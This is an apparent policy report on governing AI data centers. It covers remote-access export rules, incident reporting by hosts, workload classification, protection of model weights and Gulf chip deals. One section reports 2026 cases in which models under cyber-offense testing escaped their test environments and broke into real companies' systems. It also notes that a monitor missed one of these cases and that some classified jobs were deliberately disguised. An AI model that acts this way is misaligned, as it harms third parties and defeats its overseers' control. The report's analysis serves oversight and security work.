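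Both parts of the rule apply to Nscale's plan to rent about 6,000 newer Nvidia chips to Tencent in Indonesia. Nscale is British, so it would need a license to bring new chips into Indonesia. Tencent is Chinese, and 6,000 chips as fast as the B200 would be about 18 times the threshold for serving a Chinese company.

The rule quickly affected supply. On November 26 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told companies that build servers with its chips, including Dell and Supermicro, to stop shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether the halt was a temporary one while the companies worked out how to comply. Such a halt also affects operators with no Chinese customers.

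It has also affected financing. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026), a summary of other outlets' reporting, says that banks halted about $500 million in loans to the cloud company Aolani, and that an executive complained of having no guidance on how to apply for a license. An operator that borrowed to buy chips must make its loan payments even without a tenant.

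Replacing Chinese tenants may be difficult. A Singaporean company told the Financial Times that it was hard to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States, and that strict enforcement of Nvidia's 51% condition would hurt business. This comes from a summary by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, *媒體：英偉達要求數據中心客戶減少對華業務* (2026), though Udinmwen also reports that cloud companies expect to lose business. According to AIAIAI.FYI, CNBC found that listings of used Nvidia chips had risen since the rule was announced. Some owners may be selling their chips instead of looking for new tenants, but the number of listings doesn't prove this.

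Nscale is in a better position than most operators. Morales (2026) reports in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that Nscale's business with ByteDance helped it win deals worth billions of dollars with Anthropic and Microsoft. A smaller operator in Johor or Jakarta whose demand comes mainly from Chinese companies would have fewer options.

### Arguments over the rule

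The case for the rule is that if the United States has good reason to stop a Chinese company from buying 10,000 advanced chips, it makes little sense to let the same company use 10,000 identical chips over the internet. The rule is also harder to escape by moving abroad than most national laws. A customer refused in Norway can't avoid the rule by going to Brazil or Japan, because the license requirement applies to American chips there too.

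A Chinese developer could still turn to chips from outside the American system. Beijing has been encouraging this at home, and in 2025 it banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers. Egan and Heim worried that a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers would push them toward such chips. Case-by-case licensing is milder than a ban, but it would have much the same effect if BIS approved very few applications.

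Smuggling is another possible response. Sputnik, again citing the Financial Times, reports that in October a rack-scale set of B300 chips sold for about $600,000 on the international market and about $2.8 million in China. Earlier in 2026, US prosecutors charged several senior Supermicro employees with smuggling about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers into China. Less access to rented chips would probably raise Chinese prices further and make smuggling more profitable. That would be worse for safety, because no foreign operator can disconnect a smuggled chip.

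The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the rule's statements on the legal status of earlier deployments for Chinese customers "significant but contestable." According to Wiley, BIS had told companies since 2009 that providing cloud computing was not subject to its export rules. An operator that relied on that advice would have a reasonable defense if BIS now treated its old contracts as violations.

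The rule's authorship is also unusual. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. Operators will still have to take their questions about linked sites and recommender systems to BIS.

Some details could change. The rule is "interim final", meaning it took effect before the public could comment. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, four weeks before existing services need their licenses. Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as issues for the industry to raise.

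## Keeping records and reporting incidents

Knowing who a customer is helps an investigator only if someone can connect that customer to what happened on the machines. Three separate duties could help make that connection. A duty to keep records requires the operator to store facts it already collects in running its business, such as which customer had which chips and for how long. A duty to report incidents requires it to tell an authority, by a deadline, when something has gone wrong. A duty to inspect content requires it to read customers' prompts, outputs, code or data. Inspection is far more intrusive than record-keeping, because an operator can keep good records without reading customers' prompts.

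Heim and colleagues suggest that in many cases an operator should keep records but hand them over only when existing law requires it, for instance under a warrant. Regulators might require automatic reports about a few activities, such as very large training runs.

A law also has to define an incident. A facility incident, such as a power failure or a network intrusion, affects the data center itself. In a model incident, which can happen while the data center is working normally, a hosted model causes harm or tries to, for example by breaking into another company's systems.

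### What an operator can infer without reading customers' data

Compute accounting means estimating how many operations a customer's machines have performed. The operator can get the number of chips and the hours from the bill, as in the Larch example, but has to assume what share of the chips' peak speed the customer used.

Suppose a foreign developer rents 10,000 chips in Germany. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, and the developer uses 40% of it on average:

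10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations a second

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days

If the chips run at an assumed 40% of full speed, the developer would reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations in about a month. At full speed it would take just under 12 days, so the operator can use its billing records to rule out an earlier date if the developer trained with 16-bit numbers. Many AI chips work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, and a developer that trained with those could reach the threshold in about six days.

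An operator can refine the estimate by measuring chip activity, data transfer between machines, or power use. Heim and colleagues caution that power use does not rise in proportion to the work done, so an operator would have to calibrate the power measurements for each type of chip.

After 29 days, the German operator could prove that a particular account had 10,000 chips for that period, and it could give an upper limit on the number of operations they performed. It could not prove that the customer had trained one large model rather than five smaller ones, and it could not prove anything about the model's safety. The limit also covers only this operator's machines, and the developer might have started training the model somewhere else. Heim and colleagues want operators to estimate the rate of computing as well as the total, because a customer that computes at frontier speed for ten days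 and then leaves may be training one model in stages at several companies.

Workload classification means identifying what type of job a customer is running, mainly whether it is training a model or serving one. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to keep its chips steadily busy, with regular communication between them and little internet traffic. A model served to the public has to exchange data with its users constantly.

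Earlier classifiers had reached 95% accuracy on AI jobs involving ten model designs. Heim and colleagues doubted this accuracy would hold in a commercial data center, because researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves on a narrow range of hardware. They also thought even a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

A newer paper, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), reports better results using nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use. The researchers collected the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, missing 1.1% of training runs and wrongly flagging 3.06% of other jobs. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest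 jobs, including some the researchers had deliberately disguised. The largest machines they used had eight chips, so the results may not hold for a cluster of 10,000.

When training is rare, even a 3% false alarm rate can make most alarms false. If an operator checked 10,000 jobs a month and 100 of them were training, the classifier would correctly flag about 99 and wrongly flag about 300, so about three quarters of its alarms would be false. The operator would do much better to check only the few customers with enough chips to train a frontier model, ask each one what it is running, and investigate when the readings don't match the answer.

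A colocation provider can't collect these readings, and a developer at its own site might falsify them. Measuring electricity from outside the chip could avoid both problems. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) recorded the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 in five-second samples and distinguished training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. An inspector would not need to trust the operator's software, but someone would still have to attach a probe.

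A landlord that meters each rack separately should find it easier to notice a large training run than one that meters only the whole building, because many jobs draw power through the building's main meter at once. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models this problem as one large training run among smaller training jobs, whose power use rises and falls at similar intervals.

Even a perfect classifier would become less useful if training and serving grew more alike. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that this may happen as models do more computing while they answer and developers find more powerful ways to adapt finished models. Classification also reveals little about harm, because a model breaking into a hospital's network may produce much the same chip readings as one helping with homework.

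### Existing deadlines

Several laws already set deadlines for reporting incidents. Of those in the table, only NIS2 applies to hosts.

| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Data center or cloud company | An incident that severely disrupts its service or causes considerable damage to others | Early warning within 24 hours, fuller notification within 72 hours, final report within a month of that notification |
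| EU AI Act | Provider of a model with systemic risk | A serious incident, such as a death or major damage to property | "Without undue delay"; the EU's voluntary code of practice allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developer | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developer | A safety incident | 72 hours |

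These deadlines generally start when the company learns of the incident, so a developer that rarely checks its logs could go months without having to report anything.

The definitions leave gaps too. Under SB 53, critical safety incidents mostly involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception makes a catastrophe substantially more likely and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. If a model broke into a company's computers without injuring anyone, the developer might not have to report the break-in.

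### Models that left their tests in 2026

To measure how well a model can hack, developers ask it to break into practice systems, often with the model's usual safeguards switched off. The practice systems normally have no internet connection. In 2026 several developers and testers disclosed that models had entered real companies' systems during these tests, and often no one noticed for a long time.

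The best documented case involves OpenAI. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May one of its teams saw models using the internet without permission. OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5, after an outage, but the people leading the response did not realize how important the earlier signs were. The company made repairs and resumed testing. From July 11 to 13, its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI began investigating after a security alert on July 19 and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

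Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion on its own. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, says the company had told law enforcement but did not know which model was responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the same day to ask about the attack's effects, not yet knowing that its own models were responsible. The two companies made the connection on July 20, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already canceled them.

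*The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models also took over an application a customer was running on Modal Labs, a cloud platform in New York. Modal said the security gap was in the customer's code and that its own platform was not compromised. Under a rule that covered only facility incidents, Modal might have had nothing to report, even though the models were using its machines to attack another company.

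Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company began reviewing its records of 141,006 test runs on July 23, after OpenAI's announcement, and had found three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic notified the three affected organizations on July 27, along with Irregular, the Israeli company that had built the tests. The two organizations it could reach had not noticed the intrusions.

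In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It had found the incident in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organization that was going to investigate. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. In all four incidents, the models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open.

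Other developers had similar problems. OpenAI reported that its models also reached the internet through a misconfigured test at Irregular. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies. *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, documented 19 actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, lists a case at Meta and one involving Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

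### Would a duty on hosts have helped?

Billing records and chip readings would have been little help in detecting these incidents. The developers were running tests, as they were supposed to, and neither the number of chips nor their power draw would have revealed that a model had entered someone else's network.

Network records are more promising. Cloud companies already measure traffic into and out of their clusters, sometimes for billing. A customer could declare that certain test machines should have no internet access, and the host could alert the customer if one connected to an outside address. The host would need to see only the traffic's destination, not its contents. In Anthropic's four cases, such an alert could have exposed the mistake early in the first test. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so an alert within an hour might have prevented much of the harm.

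The same alert would have been less reliable for OpenAI, whose test machines depended on an internal service with some legitimate internet access. It would not have worked in the UK institute's test of Mythos 5 because, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains, the institute had deliberately connected the model to the internet.

The best evidence was in the developers' transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring its test logs in real time would have helped it find the problem sooner. But reading transcripts is content inspection, and it can fail. When Anthropic later tried several monitoring tools on the incidents, one that read the models' reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because it relied on the model's output describing the systems as simulated.

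| Possible duty | Anthropic's four incidents | OpenAI and Hugging Face | UK institute's test of Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host keeps billing and chip-use records | Little help | Little help | Little help |
| Host warns when supposedly offline machines connect to outside addresses | Probably much faster detection | Possibly faster | No help, because access was deliberate |
| Host keeps connection records and gives them to investigators | Useful after someone noticed | Might have identified OpenAI sooner | Useful after someone noticed |
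| Developer or tester monitors transcripts during the test | Probably faster, though one later tool missed a case | Probably faster | Probably faster |

Records held by different companies are most useful when someone can compare them. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's account of how it reconstructed about 17,600 actions by recovering logs that the models had left on the outside machine they had taken over and matching them with its own logs. If the cloud provider had been required to preserve its connection records and answer a victim's request promptly, the reconstruction could have been easier, although the records might have led only to another intermediary.

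An authority that received reports from both OpenAI and Hugging Face might have connected them before July 20 if OpenAI's report had been useful. But a reporting deadline can't make up for poor communication inside a company. A report OpenAI filed on July 5 would probably have described an outage and a compromised internal system, because the people handling the problem did not know the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May.

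Some proposed rules would not cover these cases. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require reports only of certain severe events that happen outside structured testing, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Excluding ordinary tests is reasonable because they are often meant to provoke bad behavior. But the exclusion should end when a model enters a system whose owner did not agree to the test.

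Reports from hosts would be more valuable when the developer is abroad. American developers published these accounts themselves. If a foreign developer rented machines in Germany for a similar test and didn't disclose an intrusion, the German authorities might hear about it only from the victims, and most of the victims Anthropic contacted had noticed nothing. The developer of an open-weight model has no transcripts from copies that other people run, so the host and its customer may hold the only records that connect an attack to a person.

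### Retention, privacy and false alarms

Anthropic took about seven months to discover its January incident, which is a good reason to keep basic records for at least a year. The two years in the 2024 American proposal would be safer. Prompts and answers are much more sensitive, so the 30 days that Amazon keeps them for some models seems a reasonable default. After an incident, an authority could order the host to preserve the relevant content for longer.

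European data protection law limits how long companies can keep personal data and what they can use it for. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that required telecommunications companies to keep records of almost everyone's communications for six months to two years. The court objected partly because the directive covered people with no connection to serious crime. A law that made every cloud company log every customer's connections could face the same objection. A law limited to customers with large amounts of AI computing, who are mostly companies, would be easier to defend.

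Records of chip use are also commercially sensitive, because a competitor could use them to work out when a developer started training its next model and roughly how large it was. Authorities should therefore keep operators' reports confidential and decide separately what to publish. Public databases can still help researchers count incidents. OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), an entry in one such database, covers the cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but it appeared after the companies had disclosed them.

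Operators that fear penalties may report every unusual job, as banks have done with unusual payments. Heim and colleagues suggest that operators report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Similarly, American law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material they know about, but not to search for it. A rule could likewise require hosts to report credible evidence that a model had entered someone else's system or caused serious harm, without requiring them to search all their customers' prompts for it.

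The provider of a managed model service may already screen prompts for abuse, so it could reasonably have more duties than a colocation provider. If its software or staff detected strong evidence of an attack, it should have to report the attack. A colocation provider would usually learn of an attack only from a victim or the police, and its main duty would be to preserve the tenant's contract, access records and power data.

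### Who should receive the report?

Heim and colleagues suggest that American operators with a customer based in an allied country could report to that country's government, which would then share some of the information with the United States. This could reduce conflicts with foreign privacy law, but it depends on trust between the governments. It would not work well for a Chinese developer renting chips in Germany, because the German government would have to rely on Beijing for information about a data center in Germany.

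The host state should receive the first report of a model incident because it can quickly order the operator to preserve evidence. Under NIS2, however, a cloud or data center company generally reports to the country where it has its main EU establishment, so a company based in Ireland would report incidents on machines in Frankfurt to the Irish authorities. They would then need to tell their German counterparts promptly.

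The host of a closed model should normally also tell the developer, which can investigate other copies and correct the model. An authority might ask the host to wait if the developer is under suspicion. With an open-weight model, the authority should instead warn other hosts that offer the model. The authority should also contact any victims it can identify, since they may not know anything happened.

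Evidence may still be in a third country, for example if a model in Germany attacked a French company through a machine in the United States. The Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, lets one member ask another to have data preserved for at least 60 days while it prepares a formal request for the data. All three countries are members, but China is not, so a host state investigating a Chinese developer could not use the treaty to preserve transcripts the developer holds in China. It would have to rely mainly on the operator's own records.

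## Protecting the weights

Security has to prevent the theft of model weights, because a thief can copy them without removing anything, and the copy works as well as the original. Good records can help investigators find the thief, but they can't get the stolen model back. When a developer runs its model in someone else's data center, the operator shares responsibility for preventing theft.

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids nearly all the cost of making the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organization RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards, because the developer can't filter the thief's prompts or close the thief's account.

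The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. This is not very reassuring, since national security experts told RAND that most attacks by well-resourced states never become public. RAND also counts at least one leading model, and arguably two, that leaked irreversibly, citing cases at Meta and the French developer Mistral. In both cases, the weights seem to have come from people who had them with the developer's permission, as a host does.

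In the closed-model case, a copy of the weights stays in the host's data center for as long as the service runs. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they serve users, explains that serving is more exposed than training because it spreads across rented chips and shared data centers, and the same weights stay in place through millions of requests. In the rented-compute case, the operator may never handle the files, but its machines hold the weights while the developer trains or runs the model.

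The host of an open-weight model has little to protect because, as RAND points out, securing particular copies has no value once a model is public. The host should still check that nobody has tampered with the files it runs, and it may need to protect copies that customers have retrained on confidential data. Ordinary cybersecurity rules and contracts can deal with both.

### RAND's five levels

RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each level should stop. Its researchers consulted 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover. The experts estimated how likely each of five classes of attacker was to succeed with each method. RAND assigned each security measure to the lowest level whose attackers had a realistic chance of succeeding with the method that the measure blocks.

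| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some measures at the data center |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | An ordinary commercial cloud site, with access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Guards, visitor logs, encrypted transfers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees | Searches for intruders and hidden devices; separate machines for the weights |
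| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | No personal devices near the machines; hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Supervision of everyone who enters; weights stored on a completely isolated network |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. If a guard takes bribes, the weights are still easy to steal even when the operator's network security is excellent.

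Limits on outgoing data work because weights are so large. Suppose a model's weights fill 2 terabytes, or 1.6 × 10^13 bits. A thief inside the network would need this long to send them out:

At 10 gigabits a second: 1.6 × 10^13 ÷ 10^10 = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes

At 1 megabit a second: 1.6 × 10^13 ÷ 10^6 = 1.6 × 10^7 seconds, or about 185 days

The lower limit gives the security team months to notice a theft, but it allows only about 20 thousand-word answers per second, far too few for a popular service. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some called it extremely useful, while others called it ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

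The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed more at each higher level. Some thought SL3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded that nobody could achieve SL5 in 2024. It described its lists of measures as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

### What has changed since 2024

RAND's levels are now commonly used to describe security, but developers' commitments vary. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to protecting weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public security commitments. The think tank New America found that governments mostly treat AI data centers like any others, without separate cybersecurity requirements.

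The most detailed successor is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft that Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published in March 2026. They belong to a task force that includes security staff from leading developers and colocation providers. The task force aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, so the draft concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chip designs. It is meant to protect against attackers equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

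Under the draft, the machines that hold the weights sit in a "weight enclave," an isolated area within a single building. The enclave is part of a larger network with no outside connection. A physical limit restricts how much data can leave the enclave, and staff must carry anything larger out on encrypted drives. Shielding keeps the equipment from leaking radio signals that a spy could read from outside.

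This design suits a developer that trains a model or uses it internally, but not a host that serves the public, because customers' questions have to arrive from outside. RAND had already said that SL5 for models in public use needed more research. A law that required SL5 today would therefore amount to a ban on hosting closed models.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national program to reach that level and warns that AI will increasingly help attackers with fewer resources. The models that broke into real companies in 2026 lend the warning some support. RAND defined each security level by the attackers it should stop, so a criminal gang with a capable model may now get past measures that seemed adequate for SL3 in 2024. A law that copied RAND's list of measures would need regular revision.

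Thieves may also want the methods behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the five-level approach to those methods and identifies 44 ways to steal them. Some are short enough to pass on in a brief conversation, so a data center operator can do much less to protect these methods than to protect terabytes of weights.

### Dividing the work

RAND wrote its measures for developers. When a developer rents space or machines, it and the data center operator have to divide the measures between them. The table shows a sensible division for a cloud provider.

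| Measure | Operator | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Building access | Guards the site, logs visitors, searches for hidden devices | Inspects the site and agrees who may approach its machines |
| Staff vetting | Screens guards, technicians and administrators | Screens its own staff and keeps few people near the weights |
| Hardware supply | Chooses suppliers, checks deliveries, controls repairs and disposal | Specifies which hardware it will accept |
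| Network limits | Separates the machines and enforces a limit on outgoing data | Sets the limit and designs its software to work within it |
| Encryption | Provides chips and storage that support it | Encrypts the weights before sending them |
| Key custody | Holds no keys where it can avoid it | Keeps the keys and releases them only to machines it has checked |
| Monitoring | Watches doors, network traffic and administrators | Watches who uses the weights, and how |

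If an operator holds the key to the encrypted weights it stores, encryption protects them from someone who steals a drive but not from the operator's own administrators.

The division of security duties between operator and developer depends on the service. A colocation tenant owns its machines, so it is responsible for hardware supply and most of the network, while the operator remains responsible for the building and the guards. In a managed model service, the operator takes on much of what the developer would otherwise handle. On Amazon Bedrock, for instance, Anthropic has to rely on Amazon to notice if an Amazon employee copies the weights.

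RAND includes air conditioners in the supply chain that a developer should secure at SL3, because an attacker may be able to reach the servers through other equipment in the building. In a leased data center, the landlord usually controls the cooling, and the developer may have no contract with the landlord.

Staff vetting is hard for any private company. Thiergart and colleagues propose five grades of clearance, with interviews of employees and their references for the top two. Staff entering the most sensitive areas unescorted would need the highest grade and have to go in pairs. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can be good enough without government help. Vetting is harder still for a foreign operator, because the host state's government is the one that knows most about its staff.

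An operator also cannot protect copies of the weights kept elsewhere. *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, mentions that some developers' weights were still on researchers' own laptops. An operator should not be held responsible for a theft from one of those laptops.

### Chips that keep secrets from their owner

*LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes how an administrator with full privileges on a rented machine can inspect its memory and extract the model's weights. Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains that confidential computing also protects weights during use, inside a sealed-off part of the processor called a trusted execution environment.

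In a typical arrangement, the weights reach the chip in five steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights, sends them to the data center and keeps the key.
2. The rented machine starts its protected environment and produces a report of the software loaded there. The chip signs the report with a secret that the manufacturer built into it. This step is called attestation.
3. The developer checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the software is the version it approved.
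4. If both checks succeed, the developer sends the key through an encrypted channel that ends inside the protected environment.
5. The chip decrypts the weights there and runs the model. An administrator who tries to read the protected memory gets scrambled data or nothing.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing would be a major improvement, although it was not ready for production use in mid-2024. It has since become more practical, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, attributes to support in AI chips themselves, especially Nvidia's. The survey says the main intended use is running models through cloud providers. Speed is still a concern. *LLMs in Cloud* warns that large models easily outgrow conventional protected environments and that moving encrypted data causes long delays.

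The more serious limits concern security. Thiergart and colleagues note that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200, memory isolation depends partly on the computer's main processor, so a flaw there could expose the weights. Vendors also don't claim that their commercial products withstand physical attacks, such as opening the machine and attaching probes. Software that has passed every check might still leak the weights if an attacker combined several permitted operations in an unexpected way.

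The developer still has to trust the chipmaker to keep the signing secrets safe. It often has to trust the cloud provider too, because, according to the survey, the leading services are joint products of hardware companies and cloud operators.

Confidential computing can also conflict with an operator's other duties. If it hides customers' prompts from the host, the host can't screen them for abuse or keep them for review, as Anthropic requires Amazon to do for Claude Fable 5. The two companies could put the abuse filter inside the protected environment and let it release only suspicious exchanges, but they would have to agree on that design before launch. A law that required both strong secrecy and human review should specify which exchanges the host may see.

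### American security terms for foreign data centers

The United States has tried to make good security a condition of getting its chips. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* describes the voluntary Data Center Validated End-User program, under which the government approved operators in advance to import advanced chips without a separate license for each purchase.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have expanded the program. A company headquartered in the United States or one of 18 allied countries could have sought approval to build almost anywhere if it kept at least 75% of its AI computing in those countries. Other companies could have sought approval for particular locations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists requirements for ownership, supply chains, staff and AI-specific cybersecurity, as well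 as compliance with FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest security baseline for cloud services holding unclassified data. FedRAMP High is only one of dozens of measures in RAND's SL4, so an approved site would not necessarily have reached SL4.

The rule dealt sensibly with sites that have several operators. The owner of the chips would have applied for approval. If it couldn't vouch for everything, it would have had to name the other companies involved, and the bureau could have required written assurances from them. For example, a cloud company in a leased building might have needed its landlord's assurance about the building's guards.

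The same rule placed the first American export controls on weights. They covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, according to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025), by the law firm Wiley. Sending such weights abroad would have required a license unless an exception applied, and the government would normally have refused one for destinations outside the allied group. The controls also applied to foreign developers that trained their models on American chips. They exempted open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

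None of this took effect in practice. On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule. The baseline security obligations had a later deadline of January 15, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The November 2026 rule on remote access then formally removed the control on weights, as Morrison Foerster reports.

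### American models in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates is the best example of what happens when security terms depend on negotiation. In May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced a campus in Abu Dhabi that may eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the United States would authorize such sites only with approved data center operators and cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI (The National, 2025).

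The Emirati company G42, a partner in the campus, also wanted to own advanced chips. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) describes the protections G42 offered. The company locks down its sites, buys hardware made only in Western countries and keeps computing systems physically separate from camera and cooling systems. It screens customers, workers and visitors, and doesn't let Chinese nationals work at its sites. Sensors track the machines' activity in real time, partly to spot customers who might be training very large models.

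In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each receive enough Nvidia chips for a 100-megawatt data center. The approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements," which the department did not publish. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged the department to publish them, arguing that operators needed a clear roadmap. *G42 receives US approval for advanced AI chip exports*, from the Dubai radio station Hit 96.7, reports that G42's own compliance system, approved under American guidelines, would govern the chips.

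G42 presented these measures mainly as a way to keep chips from reaching China. Locked buildings and careful screening also protect weights, but someone can steal weights without moving a chip. It isn't clear from the published descriptions who holds the encryption keys to an American developer's model or whether G42's administrators could read its weights.

The terms changed again in July 2026, when the United States moved the UAE into the same export category as its close allies. Access still depends on approval by name, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). But Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that G42, its cloud company Core42, and American companies operating in the UAE, such as Amazon and xAI, no longer need licenses for AI chips.

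*The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Just Security, 2026) argues that G42 can now host frontier models without the security conditions on earlier shipments, and that the American government has less visibility and less legal authority to protect weights there. Core42's chief executive says the change will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). The Commerce Department cited Emirati commitments to protect American technology, but Just Security saw no new ones. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement without reading the terms. Developers may have secured stricter terms by contract, but those would be private.

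The Gulf sites also face the threat of military attack, which few security plans for commercial data centers consider. Iranian drones and missiles struck data centers in Bahrain and the UAE in 2026, and Just Security reported in July that Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March. In September the UAE was revising its plans for the campus, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). A strike can force guards to leave behind drives that hold model weights. If the developer keeps the decryption keys in another country, anyone who takes those drives gets only encrypted files.

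### When the host state is the likeliest thief

Most of the division of work above assumes that the operator is on the developer's side. If the host state wants the weights and can compel the operator to cooperate, the guards, technicians and monitoring staff may all have to help steal them. RAND's estimates mostly assume a foreign state acting in secret. RAND warns that developers will find it significantly harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services have used state power for such operations at home.

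The developer's own measures would still help, such as keeping the keys abroad, requiring attestation and refusing to load the weights on any machine that failed a check. But a host state can hold a machine for months and take it apart in a laboratory, and commercial confidential computing does not cover physical attack. Using an American operator in the UAE, as Lutnick promised, puts more of the staff under American law, but the data center would still be there.

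A developer should therefore assume that a determined host state can eventually get any copy of the weights stored on its territory. If that would be unacceptable, the safest choice is to keep the weights elsewhere and serve local users over the internet. This makes responses slower and may not satisfy customers whose data must stay in the country. The developer could instead send only an older or weaker model, whose theft would do less harm.

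Diplomacy offers some protection. A government that depends on American chips and models would risk losing access to both if it were caught stealing a model's weights. That risk deters theft more when the model needs thousands of new chips every year than when a single copy is valuable enough to justify losing that access.

Chinese developers have the same problem abroad. If Tencent trains a model on chips it rents through Oracle, the model's weights will be on machines that an American company runs, and Tencent may worry that American intelligence agencies could obtain them. Tencent could limit the damage from such a leak by using those machines to train only models whose weights it plans to publish.

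### Who should set the standard and check it

The host state is the obvious regulator because it can enter the data center and fine the operator. But if it might want the weights for itself, it is a poor choice to hold the detailed audit, which lists the site's weaknesses and would help a thief. The developer's home state has more reason to protect the weights but can't inspect a foreign building without permission. The United States gained some influence through chip exports, though the UAE's experience shows how quickly export terms can change when foreign policy does.

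An industry group such as the SL5 task force has the expertise to recommend security measures, but its members include companies that would have to pay for them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that governments can monitor how a model is used only if another party can verify that its weights are secure, including against insiders, so the operator's own assurance would not be enough.

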